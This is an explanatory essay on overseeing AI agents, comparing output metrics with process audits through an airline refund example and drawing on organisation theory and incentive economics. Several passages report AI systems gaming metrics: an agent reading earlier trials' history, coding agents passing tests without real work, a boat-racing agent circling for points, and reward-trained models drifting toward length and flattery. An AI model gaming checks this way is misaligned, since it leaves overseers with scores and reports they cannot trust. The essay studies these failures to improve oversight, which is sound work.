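# Output Metrics and Process Audits in the Oversight of AI Systems

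## What do output metrics and process audits check?

Human oversight of an AI system consists of monitoring the system and intervening when it creates a risk. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that oversight must be deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns particular people to it and trains them. Those people can use an output metric to measure what the system delivers, or a process audit to examine how it produced the result. The two methods can lead to opposite verdicts on the same piece of work. This is easiest to see with an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools to look up and change records as well as write text.

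### One refund, two runs

Suppose an airline lets an AI agent handle cancellations and refunds, under the rules that *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets for a simulated airline in which it tests agents. The agent must obtain the customer's user number, the reservation number and the reason for cancelling. Customers may cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, or at any time if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class passengers may still cancel, but economy passengers need travel insurance and a health or weather reason that it covers. Before the agent changes the database, it must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. The refund goes to the original payment method in 5 to 7 business days.

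The booking software does not enforce the cancellation rules, so an agent can cancel an ineligible ticket. In the online shop in the same benchmark, the agent must confirm the customer's identity by email address, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already supplied a user number.

Suppose a customer who is ill and has insurance asks to cancel an economy seat three days after booking it. Two runs of the agent could handle her request differently and leave the database in the same state. In one run, the agent finds her account through her email address, opens the reservation, sees the insurance, asks why she wants to cancel, tells her the refund will take 5 to 7 business days, and cancels after she agrees. In the other, it accepts her user number as proof of identity, opens the reservation, never asks for a reason, promises the refund by the next day, and cancels after she agrees.

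### Measuring the result

An AI system's *output* is what it delivers or changes when it finishes a task, in this case the cancelled reservation and the refund entry. The agent's closing message is weak evidence of that output. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The test is whether the reservation exists in the database.

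Anthropic and many writers on agents call that final state the "outcome". But *outcome* better suits the later effect of an output in the world, which also needs a name. In the refund case, the outcome is whether the money reaches the customer's card within the promised number of days. If an impostor had written the messages, the outcome would include the real passenger arriving at the gate to find that she has no seat.

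An *output metric* is a number that an overseer uses to judge performance, computed from outputs or from outcomes once they are known. The airline might compute the share of test conversations that end with the correct database, or the share of refunds that customers later dispute. A *grader*, which can be a test, a program, a model or a person, scores the individual cases. Yao and colleagues write each task so that only one final database is possible under the policy and the customer's wishes, and they use a program to compare the agent's database with it. The program also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as a sum of money. A run scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

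Even the same benchmark can be graded in different ways. For τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes success as requiring both the right final database and the truth of a set of plain-language assertions. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a setup using the airline tasks where only an exact database match counts. A reader comparing two success rates needs to know which grading method produced each.

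Scores for single runs still have to become one number, and here too there is a choice. Suppose the agent attempts the same refund task ten times and gets it right eight times. The plain success rate is 80%. Yao and colleagues also propose a measure of consistency, pass^k, the chance that *all* of k attempts succeed. With c successes in n attempts, the estimate for one task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

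where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n; averaging over tasks gives the final figure. For four attempts at the refund this is 70/210, or about 33%. The older measure pass@k, the chance that *at least one* of k attempts succeeds, gives 100% on the same ten runs, since any four of them must include a success. For software that can discard its failures pass@k may be the right number. A customer gets one conversation, and the airline should care more about pass^k.

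Both refund runs pass the database check. Yao and colleagues noted this limit in their own grader. They write that a full score may be "necessary but not sufficient", and mention an agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

### Examining how the agent got there

To tell the two refund runs apart, someone has to read the *trace*, the recorded sequence of an AI system's messages, tool calls and observations in one run. A *process audit* examines how a result was produced, and in its smallest form it compares one trace with the rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides what an agent does into reads, writes and messages, because each calls for different checks. For a read, the auditor checks that the agent had authority to see the data. For a write, the auditor checks that it complies with policy and considers whether anyone can reverse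 it. For a message, the auditor compares it with the data the agent retrieved, the policy text and the actions the agent took. Applied to the refund, these checks give the following results.

| Entry in the trace | What the auditor checks | Careful run | Careless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opens the reservation | Did an identity check come first? | Yes, by email address | No |
| Agent says when the money will arrive | Does the message match the policy? | Yes | No, it promises tomorrow |
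| Agent cancels the booking | Did the agent establish that the fare rules allow it? | Yes, insurance and illness | No, it never learned the reason |
| Agent cancels the booking | Did the customer say yes first? | Yes | Yes |
| Agent confirms the cancellation | Did the agent make the tool call it describes? | Yes | Yes |

The careless run ends in the right state only because the customer was in fact ill and was the account holder. Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for a run like this, which reaches the required end state but breaks a mandatory rule.

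An audit like this requires someone to decide beforehand what evidence would settle each question. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of customer-service agents in regulated industries, does this with "rule cards". Each card gives a rule's legal source, when it applies, the behaviour it requires, the evidence to look for in the trace and the criterion for passing. One card covers a US banking regulation that applies when a bank wants written confirmation of an error a customer has reported by voice. The bank must say so and give the address when it receives the report. The card turns this into a check that the notice appears in the trace before the agent asks the customer to confirm the draft dispute. Code checks the order of events and tool use, a language model checks the wording for problems such as misleading promises, and a run must pass both checks. Yu and colleagues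 add that failing a card means failing the benchmark's version of the rule, which does not establish that anyone broke the law.

The promise of money by tomorrow is a borderline case. The customer receives the message, so it is part of the system's output, and the airline could build a metric by counting conversations that contain a false statement. But the grader would need the policy, and often the trace as well, because a database comparison cannot detect the falsehood. Metrics and audits overlap here, since an overseer who audits many traces and counts the violations also produces a number.

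### Four things that "process" can mean

So far "process" has meant an agent's actions and stated reasoning in a single run. It can also mean the signals a developer used to train the agent, how the developer built and tested it, or how an organisation manages risk. An auditor reads different documents for each meaning.

For a single run, the documents are the trace, the tool logs, the policy and the relevant database records. A log entry for an email lookup deserves more trust than the agent's claim to have verified the customer, because the entry records an event and the claim is only text from the model. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of AI agents based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, warn that a model's written explanations of its steps can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Cao and colleagues concede that an audit of behaviour alone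 will miss an agent that reaches the right action by faulty inference, and they suggest logging the reasoning as well. Stated reasoning is probably best used to suggest what the auditor should look for among the actions.

A process audit can also examine the earlier stage of training, in which developers reward some of a model's attempts more than others. The auditor reads the program that computes the reward, the instructions to human raters or grading models, and a sample of scored attempts. If the refund agent's developer rewarded only a correct final database, the careful and careless runs would have earned the same reward, and training would not have favored the careful one. The auditor also has to establish which version of the model the airline runs. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that training on human feedback may keep a model from producing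 a bad output it is capable of, and that a user can reverse this by training the model further.

Building and testing a system leaves the developer with test cases, model solutions, records of changes and evidence that the graders work. An auditor can easily turn Anthropic's advice to developers into a checklist that covers whether two experts would independently give the same verdict on each test case, whether a known solution passes all the graders, and whether the tests include requests that the agent should refuse. An agent that refunds everybody would get a perfect score on a test set made up entirely of eligible refunds. Each trial should also start from a clean environment, because Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by looking at the history of earlier trials. An auditor of *CXBench* itself would read how its 53 rule cards were developed,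 and might question the use of software engineers as the three experts who reviewed each card's interpretation, although industry collaborators also helped review the rules.

At the level of the organisation, an audit checks who would notice a problem and what they could do about it. Gaube and colleagues separate three layers of responsibility. Employees can correct or halt a single decision in real time, developers monitor performance over many cases and redesign or retrain the system, and compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts. For the airline, an auditor would read the assignment of duties, training records, incident reports, the procedure for passing complaints to developers, and the log of times someone stopped the agent. Staffing matters as much as the written procedure. Passi and Singh describe users who are formally responsible for an agent but lack the time, authority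 or information to supervise it, and who mostly serve to take the blame. A roster that leaves a reviewer a few seconds for each refund is evidence of this problem.

### Before, during and after a run

Oversight also varies by when it happens. Passi and Singh call what people do before a run *steering*, what they do while the agent works *real-time monitoring*, and the review afterwards *post-hoc auditing*. The airline steers when it caps the refund an agent may issue, monitors when an employee approves a large refund before it goes through, and audits when somebody reads last week's traces. Manheim and Homewood instead call operational measures taken before or during a run *control*, and keep *oversight* for review after the event and for governance. In their terms, the refund cap is control and reading last week's traces is oversight. *CXBench* has a control of this kind in its default mode,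 where the agent can only draft a submission and the surrounding software files it once the customer has confirmed the matching details. Metrics can also be collected before or after launch. Anthropic recommends automated tests before launch and monitoring of live use afterwards, though live conversations lack the known correct answer that a test has, such as how the database should end.

### Two different questions

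An output metric measures how often an outcome occurs. If an airline samples 1,000 refund requests and finds that 960 left the database correct, it can estimate that about 96% of similar requests will do the same. The estimate may not hold for other kinds of requests, and it doesn't show what went wrong in the other 40.

An audit can establish from a single trace that a rule was broken. The careless refund run is a violation however common such runs are, but its trace cannot show how common they are. Audits can also provide a reason to expect good or bad results in future. Passi and Singh report a laboratory case in which an agent had to compare the walking speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group. The agent used one fly to represent them all, and its numbers happened to fall within the permitted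 error. Anyone who knows the agent did this has grounds to distrust its next result, because the next fly it chooses may be unusual. How much evidence an overseer can get from metrics or audits depends on the work, which is why the organisation theorist William Ouchi and the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified jobs by what a supervisor can observe or measure.

Whether an audit should check a step depends on what the step is for. Anthropic advises developers that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. Its model Opus 4.5, for example, failed a τ²-bench booking task as written because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better solution. Yet Anthropic's illustrative test for a refund agent requires a call to an identity-verification tool as well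 as a completed refund. The order in which the agent opens records matters only as a means to a correct refund, so an auditor who insists on one order will penalize good work. The identity check protects the real account holder, and the airline owes her that check even when she turns out to be the one requesting the refund.

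## Which AI tasks have outputs that can be measured reliably?

A reliable measure of output can save a great deal of supervision, so an organisation that hands work to AI systems will want to know which tasks have one. In the late 1970s, a large company's parts division needed only 22 people to buy about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers, while the warehouse that stored and shipped the parts employed about 1,400, including about 150 managers. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) attributes the difference to what each supervisor had to examine. Purchasing agents asked three or four manufacturers for prices, so their manager could mostly check each decision against one criterion, cost. The warehouse foreman had no test that simple, so he watched people pick and pack, compared what he saw with written rules, and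 stopped to ask why someone was doing a job in a particular way.

### Ouchi's grid

Ouchi sorts jobs by whether a supervisor can measure the outputs and whether anyone knows which steps produce good ones. This gives four categories, each with its own form of control. Behaviour control, his term for watching how people work, corresponds to a process audit.

| | People know which steps work | Nobody knows which steps work |
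|---|---|---|
| **Outputs are measurable** | Apollo moon programme: behaviour control or output control | Fashion boutique: output control |
| **Outputs are hard to measure** | Tin-can plant: behaviour control | Research laboratory: "clan" control, through selection and shared values |

Apollo's engineers could specify every step, and the result was unambiguous, since the capsule either got to the moon and back or it didn't. Ouchi expects an organisation that can either monitor the process or measure the output to choose whichever is cheaper. A failure would have been so expensive for Apollo that it was cheaper to have hundreds of ground controllers watch each step. Measuring the output would have revealed a failure only after the crew had died. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that sets the doses on hospital drug pumps, even if its mistakes are easy to recognise afterwards.

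A boutique can measure a fashion buyer's results by how far it has to mark down the buyer's leftover dresses, how fast the stock turns over, and the buyer's sales and profit margin, even though nobody can write rules that would turn someone into a good buyer. Some AI tasks also have outputs that can be measured without knowing how they were produced. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates many candidate solutions and keeps improving the best. It works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of unit size. Anyone can compute the size of the outer hexagon and check that the 11 inside it don't overlap, without knowing why the system tried that arrangement.

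In the tin-can plant, engineers understand the machines so well that if every step goes to plan, the cans must be good and nobody has to inspect them. Cans are an odd example of an output that is hard to measure, because anyone can inspect one. A better example might be a list of 100 invoices that an AI agent has to draw at random for checking. The list looks much the same whether the draw was fair or the agent skipped one supplier, but the trace shows whether the agent called a random-number generator and used everything it returned.

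A research laboratory cannot reliably judge work by either its process or its output. A company cannot write rules that lead to a scientific breakthrough, and a discovery may take ten, twenty or even fifty years to be fully appreciated. The laboratory therefore hires a few people whose long training has taught them the right values, and it reinforces those values through seminars, conferences and publication. Ouchi warns against relying on measurement in such cases, because he expects a control system built on unreliable measurements to reward a narrow range of maladaptive behaviour.

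Some field evidence supports the distinction between the columns. Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, studied how 54 shops paid their sales staff and found that the choice of pay scheme depended strongly on how far an employer could specify the right behaviour for the task in advance. The cost of measuring results and the uncertainty of the business also affected the choice. Eisenhardt also treats information as something an organisation can buy, for example through better accounts or extra layers of management, so a job's place in the grid can change.

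### Why managers count outputs

In a 1975 field study of employees across five levels of hierarchy, Ouchi and M. A. Maguire found that the use of output control and the use of behaviour control varied independently and had different causes. Managers used behaviour control when they knew which means led to which ends, and so could give useful instructions. They used output control when they needed to show other people legitimate evidence of performance. The grid can give the different impression that a manager uses one form of control in place of the other, and *Organizational Controls and Performance Outcomes*, a meta-analysis, lists Ouchi's 1979 paper among the works that treated the forms of control as substitutes.

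The two works are compatible if one reads the grid as describing which controls can work and the 1975 study as describing which controls managers adopt. The study implies that a success rate on a dashboard may exist because a board, a customer or a regulator wanted a number, so its existence is very weak evidence that the task has a measurable output.

### Wilson's four kinds of agency

In his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, James Q. Wilson classified government agencies in a similar grid, by whether managers can observe their staff's work and whether they can observe its effects. Managers can observe both in a production agency, only the work in a procedural agency, only the effects in a craft agency, and neither in a coping agency.

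Tavich (2017), in *Social Sector Productivity*, applied the scheme to New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development and found all four kinds of work there. Paying income support to older people is production work. Policy advice is procedural, because the minister receives the advice but its effect is uncertain. Helping people into employment is craft work, and child protection is coping. Some work did not fit the categories neatly. Preventing fraud, for example, is part of administering income support but takes far more discretion than the rest of the job. Wilson advised using the typology "with caution", and according to *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, scholars have relied on it although nobody had systematically measured its dimensions at any level of government.

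Wilson uses "outputs" to mean the day-to-day work that staff do, such as a social worker's visit to a family. In the terms used for the refund agent, this work is process, so Wilson's usage can mislead readers who come to it from AI. When a follower of Wilson says that a coping agency has unobservable outputs, they are mainly complaining that nobody can see or prescribe the work.

A manager rarely sits in on a home visit, but an overseer can read an AI agent's whole trace. If visibility were the only test, much AI work would no longer belong in Wilson's craft and coping cells. It would stay in the same column of Ouchi's grid, because a complete record of a conversation does not show whether the advice in it was good. Tavich says that work in craft and coping tasks is hard to observe because officials have discretion, and discretion remains a difficulty even when every word is recorded.

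### Six questions about a task

Ouchi treats the ability to measure outputs as either high or low, but for AI tasks it helps to divide it into separate properties. Wei lists five that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check correlates closely with quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as accept or reject them. He chose these with training in mind. An overseer doesn't need all of them but does need others that Wei leaves out.

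1. Do competent people agree on what a good output is? Everyone accepts the same completed sudoku. Two lawyers may want different things from the same contract.
2. Does the result appear soon enough to act on? An overseer can often wait a week. Waiting ten years is of little use if the developer replaces the system after one.
3. Does the grader reach the verdicts that experts would? This applies to test programs and human raters as much as to models.
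4. Does the measure cover everything that matters? Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.
5. Can the overseer credit the result to the system? Eisenhardt points out that good outcomes can follow poor effort and bad outcomes good effort, because competitors, governments and the weather also play a part. Tavich adds that clients and other agencies often help to produce a result, which makes it hard to say who caused it.
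6. Is the grader beyond the system's influence? A customer who rates the refund agent as the chat closes may well prefer the careless run, which promised the money by tomorrow, to the careful one, which told the truth.

The table gives rough answers for typical cases of eight kinds of work. A particular deployment may do better or worse.

| Task | Agreed standard | Time to result | Grader matches experts | Coverage | Credit to the system | Grader out of reach |
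|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Yes, for a fixed statement | Often minutes | Yes, on validity | Validity only | Clear | Yes, if the system cannot alter the checker or statement |
| Code with tests | For the behaviour tested | Minutes | Depends on the tests | Partial | Clear | Only if the agent cannot edit the tests |
| Short-range forecasts | Yes, if the question is precise | Days or weeks | Events decide | Good for accuracy | Clear over many questions | Usually |
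| Image triage | Mostly | Minutes for a second reading, months for follow-up | Weaker on borderline scans | Partial | Shared with clinicians | Yes |
| Customer service | For records, yes; for tone, less so | Minutes, or weeks for disputes | Varies by check | Partial | Shared with customers and staff | Not if customers give the score |
| Legal or medical advice | In routine cases | Months or years | Experts can differ | Poor | Shared with whoever acts on it | Weak, since fluent text can persuade |
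| Open-ended research | Little | Years or decades | Reviewers can differ | Poor | Shared with later work | Weak |
| Long-range policy advice | Little | Decades, or never | No settled answer to match | Poor | Very unclear | Weak |

A quick and precise test is not enough to measure output reliably. For example, a code patch can pass every test even though the project's maintainers would refuse to merge it. The database check on refunds has the same weakness.

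Forecasting does better than one might expect for work about the future. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't; lower is better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 80%, and one system says 80% while another says 60%. Their expected scores are

0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16

0.8 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.20,

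so the better forecaster wins on average. On any single question, though, the worse one has a 20% chance of coming out ahead, because the event may not happen. This is Eisenhardt's point about luck in numerical form. It fades over many separate questions, which is why next week's weather suits an output metric and a single forecast for 2060 does not.

Image triage software sorts medical scans so that a doctor reads the urgent ones first. Measurements of its accuracy can be both delayed and biased. A biopsy can confirm a tumour that the software flagged, but doctors seldom take a biopsy from a patient whose scan looked clear. False alarms are discovered within weeks, but missed tumours are discovered perhaps a year later, or appear only in another hospital's records. A hospital that computes accuracy from biopsies alone will therefore overlook most of the misses. To find them, it can have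 specialists read a random sample of the scans that the software passed as clear, although the sample has to be very large if missed tumours are rare.

### What a proof checker certifies

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, so that a program called a proof checker can test every inference against fixed logical rules. The checker's result is close to an ideal output metric for the validity of the argument. It doesn't depend on whether the author had a deep insight or tried a million combinations, so an overseer doesn't need to read a trace of the author's work to know whether the proof is valid.

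However, the checker verifies only the formal statement, and somebody still has to decide whether that statement means what the mathematicians intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. An AI system might formalise it as the claim that for every number N there are primes p and q, both greater than N, that differ by at most 2. The proof of this claim takes a few lines, because p and q may be the same prime and Euclid showed that there are infinitely many primes. The checker would correctly accept the proof, even though it shows nothing about twin primes.

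Software conventions cause similar trouble. Lean treats 1/0 as 0, and 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, so a statement that looks false on paper can have a valid formal proof. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any statement can be proved from them.

To confirm that a formal proof establishes the intended theorem, mathematicians need to read the statement, its assumptions and all the definitions it depends on, and stop the AI system from changing them afterwards. This can save a lot of work when the proof runs to thousands of lines and the statement fits on a page. It saves less in a new field, where the definitions are long and most of the difficulty lies in choosing them. Formal verification of software has a similar limit, because a proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification describes what the users need.

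### When the graders are people

Most professional work has no checker, and the best available grader is another professional. In OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 test with tasks from a wide range of occupations, experienced professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The professionals sometimes disagreed, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them somewhat less often than they agreed with one another.

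A rate of agreement needs some interpretation. On a choice between two documents, two people who flip coins will agree half the time. Suppose that two lawyers agree on 70% of such comparisons, that each pair does have a better document, and that each lawyer independently picks it with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.7, which gives q ≈ 0.82.

Under these assumptions, even a perfect grader would match a single lawyer only about 82% of the time. A model that agrees with experts 75% of the time may therefore be more than 75% accurate. The majority verdict of three lawyers would be correct about 91% of the time.

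The assumption that graders err independently is optimistic. If all the lawyers like long, confident memos, they will agree more often but make the same mistakes, and a model trained to imitate them will learn the same preference. High agreement shows that graders share a standard, but other evidence, such as how the advice turned out for clients, is needed to show that the standard is good. Disagreement doesn't always come from error, either. Two doctors may rank the same treatment plans differently because one gives more weight to a longer life and the other to fewer side effects. Adding graders cannot resolve that difference, but the patient's own preferences might.

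### Does ease of checking predict automation?

Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. He calls this verifier's law and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He has in mind reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. An automatic check on solutions can serve as the reward, and a fast, accurate check gives a lot of signal per hour of training.

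People can partly control how easy an output is to check. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and that good test cases spare a reviewer from reading code line by line. Some outputs are harder to make easy to check. Finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people takes years, even though proposing it takes a moment, and checking all the claims in an essay can take longer than writing it.

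The mechanism is plausible, but Wei's evidence for the law is weak. He observes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He also observes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. A proper test would rank tasks by ease of verification beforehand, spend similar effort on training for each, and compare the gains. Wei reports no such test, and without a scale for verifiability, the words "in proportion" have no exact meaning.

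There is also a fair amount of evidence against a strict reading of the law. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research organisation Ought, said in a talk some years ago that machine learning could only solve problems with an easily specified metric. He gave the choice between laser eye surgery and glasses as an example of a question it couldn't answer. Language models trained on human writing and human ratings now routinely answer such questions, but there is still no easy way to tell whether the answers are good. It seems safer to claim only that ease of checking affects how fast a system improves at a task, and that it affects even more how well anyone can demonstrate the improvement.

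Automation in the ordinary sense, where an organisation stops using people for a job, depends not only on training but also on cost, liability and the harm a mistake could do, none of which is a property of the check. The check may also become less effective over time. *The Verification Horizon and the Anchor That Doesn't Move* (2026) reports the conclusion of the Qwen team, who build Alibaba's language models, that no fixed reward stays effective as a coding agent grows more capable, because the agent also gets better at passing the check without doing the work. A task that scores well on the six questions this year would need to be reassessed after the next model.

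### When neither results nor good steps are known

Stuhlmüller cites choosing which charitable causes to support as an example of the hardest kind of task. The effects may take ten years or more to appear, and even then people may disagree about whether they were good. When results are this hard to judge, a client would normally have reason to examine the adviser's reasoning instead. But the client went to the adviser because the adviser knows more, so the client is badly placed to judge the reasoning too.

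Ouchi's laboratory deals with this through trust. He argues that an organisation can tolerate great uncertainty about performance only if its members' goals hardly differ from its own. With a scientist, the evidence for shared goals includes years of training, a reputation and colleagues who know the person well. It is not obvious what the equivalent evidence would be for an AI system. A developer can train a model to express the right values, but it is also hard to measure whether the model has them. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, favor borrowing from organisation theory but say that it needs adapting first. Clan control relies on members having human experience and keeping to their roles. Agents built on language models lack that experience and do not keep to their assigned roles consistently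 over long exchanges.

An overseer can instead split the task. In Stuhlmüller's proposal, called factored evaluation, a person who wants advice on eye surgery asks smaller questions with checkable answers, such as which factors the most recent clinical trial mentions, and uses the answers to work up to the original question. Ought tried the method on reading comprehension. Some participants read a long article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. One of these "experts" had to answer questions honestly and another had to mislead. A judge who had not read the article had to choose between their answers on whether the ship could have worked. By asking about each supporting claim in turn, the judge could reduce the decision to a choice between two quotations, one of which plainly said that the television programme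 *MythBusters* had built a small boat of the material but doubted that a carrier was possible.

This demonstrates how the method is meant to work, but Stuhlmüller says he does not yet know which questions, if any, it works for reliably. Every dispute in the experiment could be settled by checking the article. There is no comparable source for deciding which charity to fund, and someone still has to weigh the answers to the small questions against each other.

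Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* considers using AI systems to work out how to make AI systems safe. He distinguishes empirical research, where experiments provide feedback, from conceptual research, which he considers harder to evaluate because a judge has little to go on except the argument. He sees promise in automating the empirical work first and using the results to help with the conceptual work. This leaves open how much experiments can help with the conceptual work.

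Another option is to wait for the outcome, which works best when there is an earlier sign of it. Tavich distinguishes intermediate outcomes, which appear sooner, from ultimate ones, which may take years. A ministry that takes an AI system's advice on reducing poverty could look at school attendance after twelve months, if it has good reason to think that attendance leads to higher incomes later. It could also ask the system about past decisions and compare its advice with what happened, although its training data may include the results. By the time the ultimate outcome is known, the ministry will probably be using a different model, so the outcome will mostly be evidence about the old one.

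When an overseer can't judge a system's output by splitting the task into checkable parts or by waiting for results, it can restrict what the system does. A ministry might let the system find studies, check calculations and list objections, since staff can verify each of these, but leave the recommendation to people who must defend it in public. Or it might accept the system's recommendation only for a pilot scheme that it can stop. These limits could lead to worse decisions if the system's judgement is better than the staff's, and the ministry has no reliable way to find out whether it is.

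## Why can an easily measured output mislead?

When a developer uses a task's check as the reward in training, the check becomes subject to *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to lose its value as evidence once people use it as a target. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a discussion of monetary economics, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The usual version today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

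A score can also mislead without any such pressure. The measure may leave out part of what matters, the grader may make mistakes, or the test may differ from the work the system will do. To fix a metric, an overseer has to know which of these problems it has, because a more accurate grader won't help if the measure leaves out something important.

### Code that passes its tests

Tests of code, like the database check on refunds, leave out part of what matters. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described an experiment with 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt them. In 38% of attempts, the model's code passed the tests that the projects' developers had written. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready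 to merge as it stood.

All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. Tests that only run the code can't detect either fault. The submissions still had some value, since METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each of the 18 tasks.

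A partial measure can do harm when the qualities it leaves out don't improve along with the one it measures. In this small sample, they hardly improved. Documentation fell short in 75% of the submissions that passed the tests, compared with 89% of those that failed.

### What a partial reward costs

Economists have studied the same problem in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and good writing, and concluded that a fixed wage would be better.

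Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its risk, which comes from luck, and its distortion, which comes from a mismatch between what the measure rewards and what the employer values. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, uses simple algebra to show the harm distortion does in a version with two activities.

Let a = (a₁, a₂) be the effort an agent puts into two activities. Let f hold the value of a unit of each activity to the employer, and g the amount that a unit of each adds to the measure. Ignoring luck,

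true value = f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

measured performance = g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

cost of effort = ½|a|² = ½(a₁² + a₂²).

The employer pays b for each unit of measured performance, on top of any fixed salary. The agent chooses a to make b(g·a) − ½|a|² as large as possible, which gives a = bg. Effort therefore goes wherever the measure points, and b decides how much of it there is. Pay only moves money between the two parties, so their joint surplus is the true value minus the cost of effort:

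S(b) = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|².

The surplus is largest when b = f·g / |g|², where it equals (f·g)² / (2|g|²). Since f·g = |f||g| cos θ, with θ the angle between f and g, this maximum is ½|f|² cos² θ. An employer who could dictate effort would choose a = f and get a surplus of ½|f|². The best reward based on this measure therefore yields a fraction cos² θ of that surplus.

Suppose the two activities, writing working code and documenting it, are equally valuable, and the measure covers only the code. Then f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), so the angle θ between them is 45 degrees and cos² θ is one half.

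| Reward strength b | Effort on code | Effort on documentation | True value | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Ideal, with effort dictated | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The best reward strength, b = 1, yields half the ideal surplus. Doubling it doubles the measured score and leaves no surplus at all.

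A measure that counts something worthless does as badly as one that misses something valuable. With f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), the best reward strength is ½ and the share is again one half. A grading model that favours long answers has the first fault. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this might arise: because informative answers tend to be both long and good, the grading model learns to score length, and selecting for high scores then gives longer answers that are no better.

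In the table, documentation stays at zero because nobody pays for it, and raising the reward for code never reduces it. Gibbons points out that this cost function rules out activities that compete for the agent's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow activities to compete. They also assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. A bonus on one activity then draws effort away from the other. Their example is a home renovation where the completion date is easy to measure but the builder's care and courtesy are impossible to measure. If the job is worthless without the care, the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time. They also suggest splitting jobs, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest.

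Gibbons, drawing on Baker's work, warns that a measure can correlate strongly with true value and still make a poor reward. A division's earnings and its firm's share price both rise and fall with the business cycle, but a manager paid on this year's earnings has no reason to invest for the long run. Similarly, larger models may both pass more tests and write better documentation, but it wouldn't follow that rewarding test passes improves the documentation.

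### How far does a trained model resemble a paid agent?

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the reward a developer sets for a model is incomplete for reasons similar to those that make an employer's contract incomplete. Nobody can foresee every situation, each extra term takes effort to write, and some of what matters is hard to put into a form that a court or a learning algorithm can use. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to spin in circles around the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

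Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to trained models. They assume that a model has a fixed budget of effort and that each quality of its work has a true weight w. The model behaves as if a quality had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w when the grader rewards it at rate r, and only (1 − λ)w when the grader doesn't cover it. λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward drives behaviour instead of the designer's real aims. Suppose that λ is 0.5, every true weight is 1, and human raters reward accuracy at 1 and pleasantness at 2. The effective weights are then 1 for accuracy, 1.5 for pleasantness and 0.5 for anything the raters can't see. The result is a model that flatters people, a fault also found in real models.

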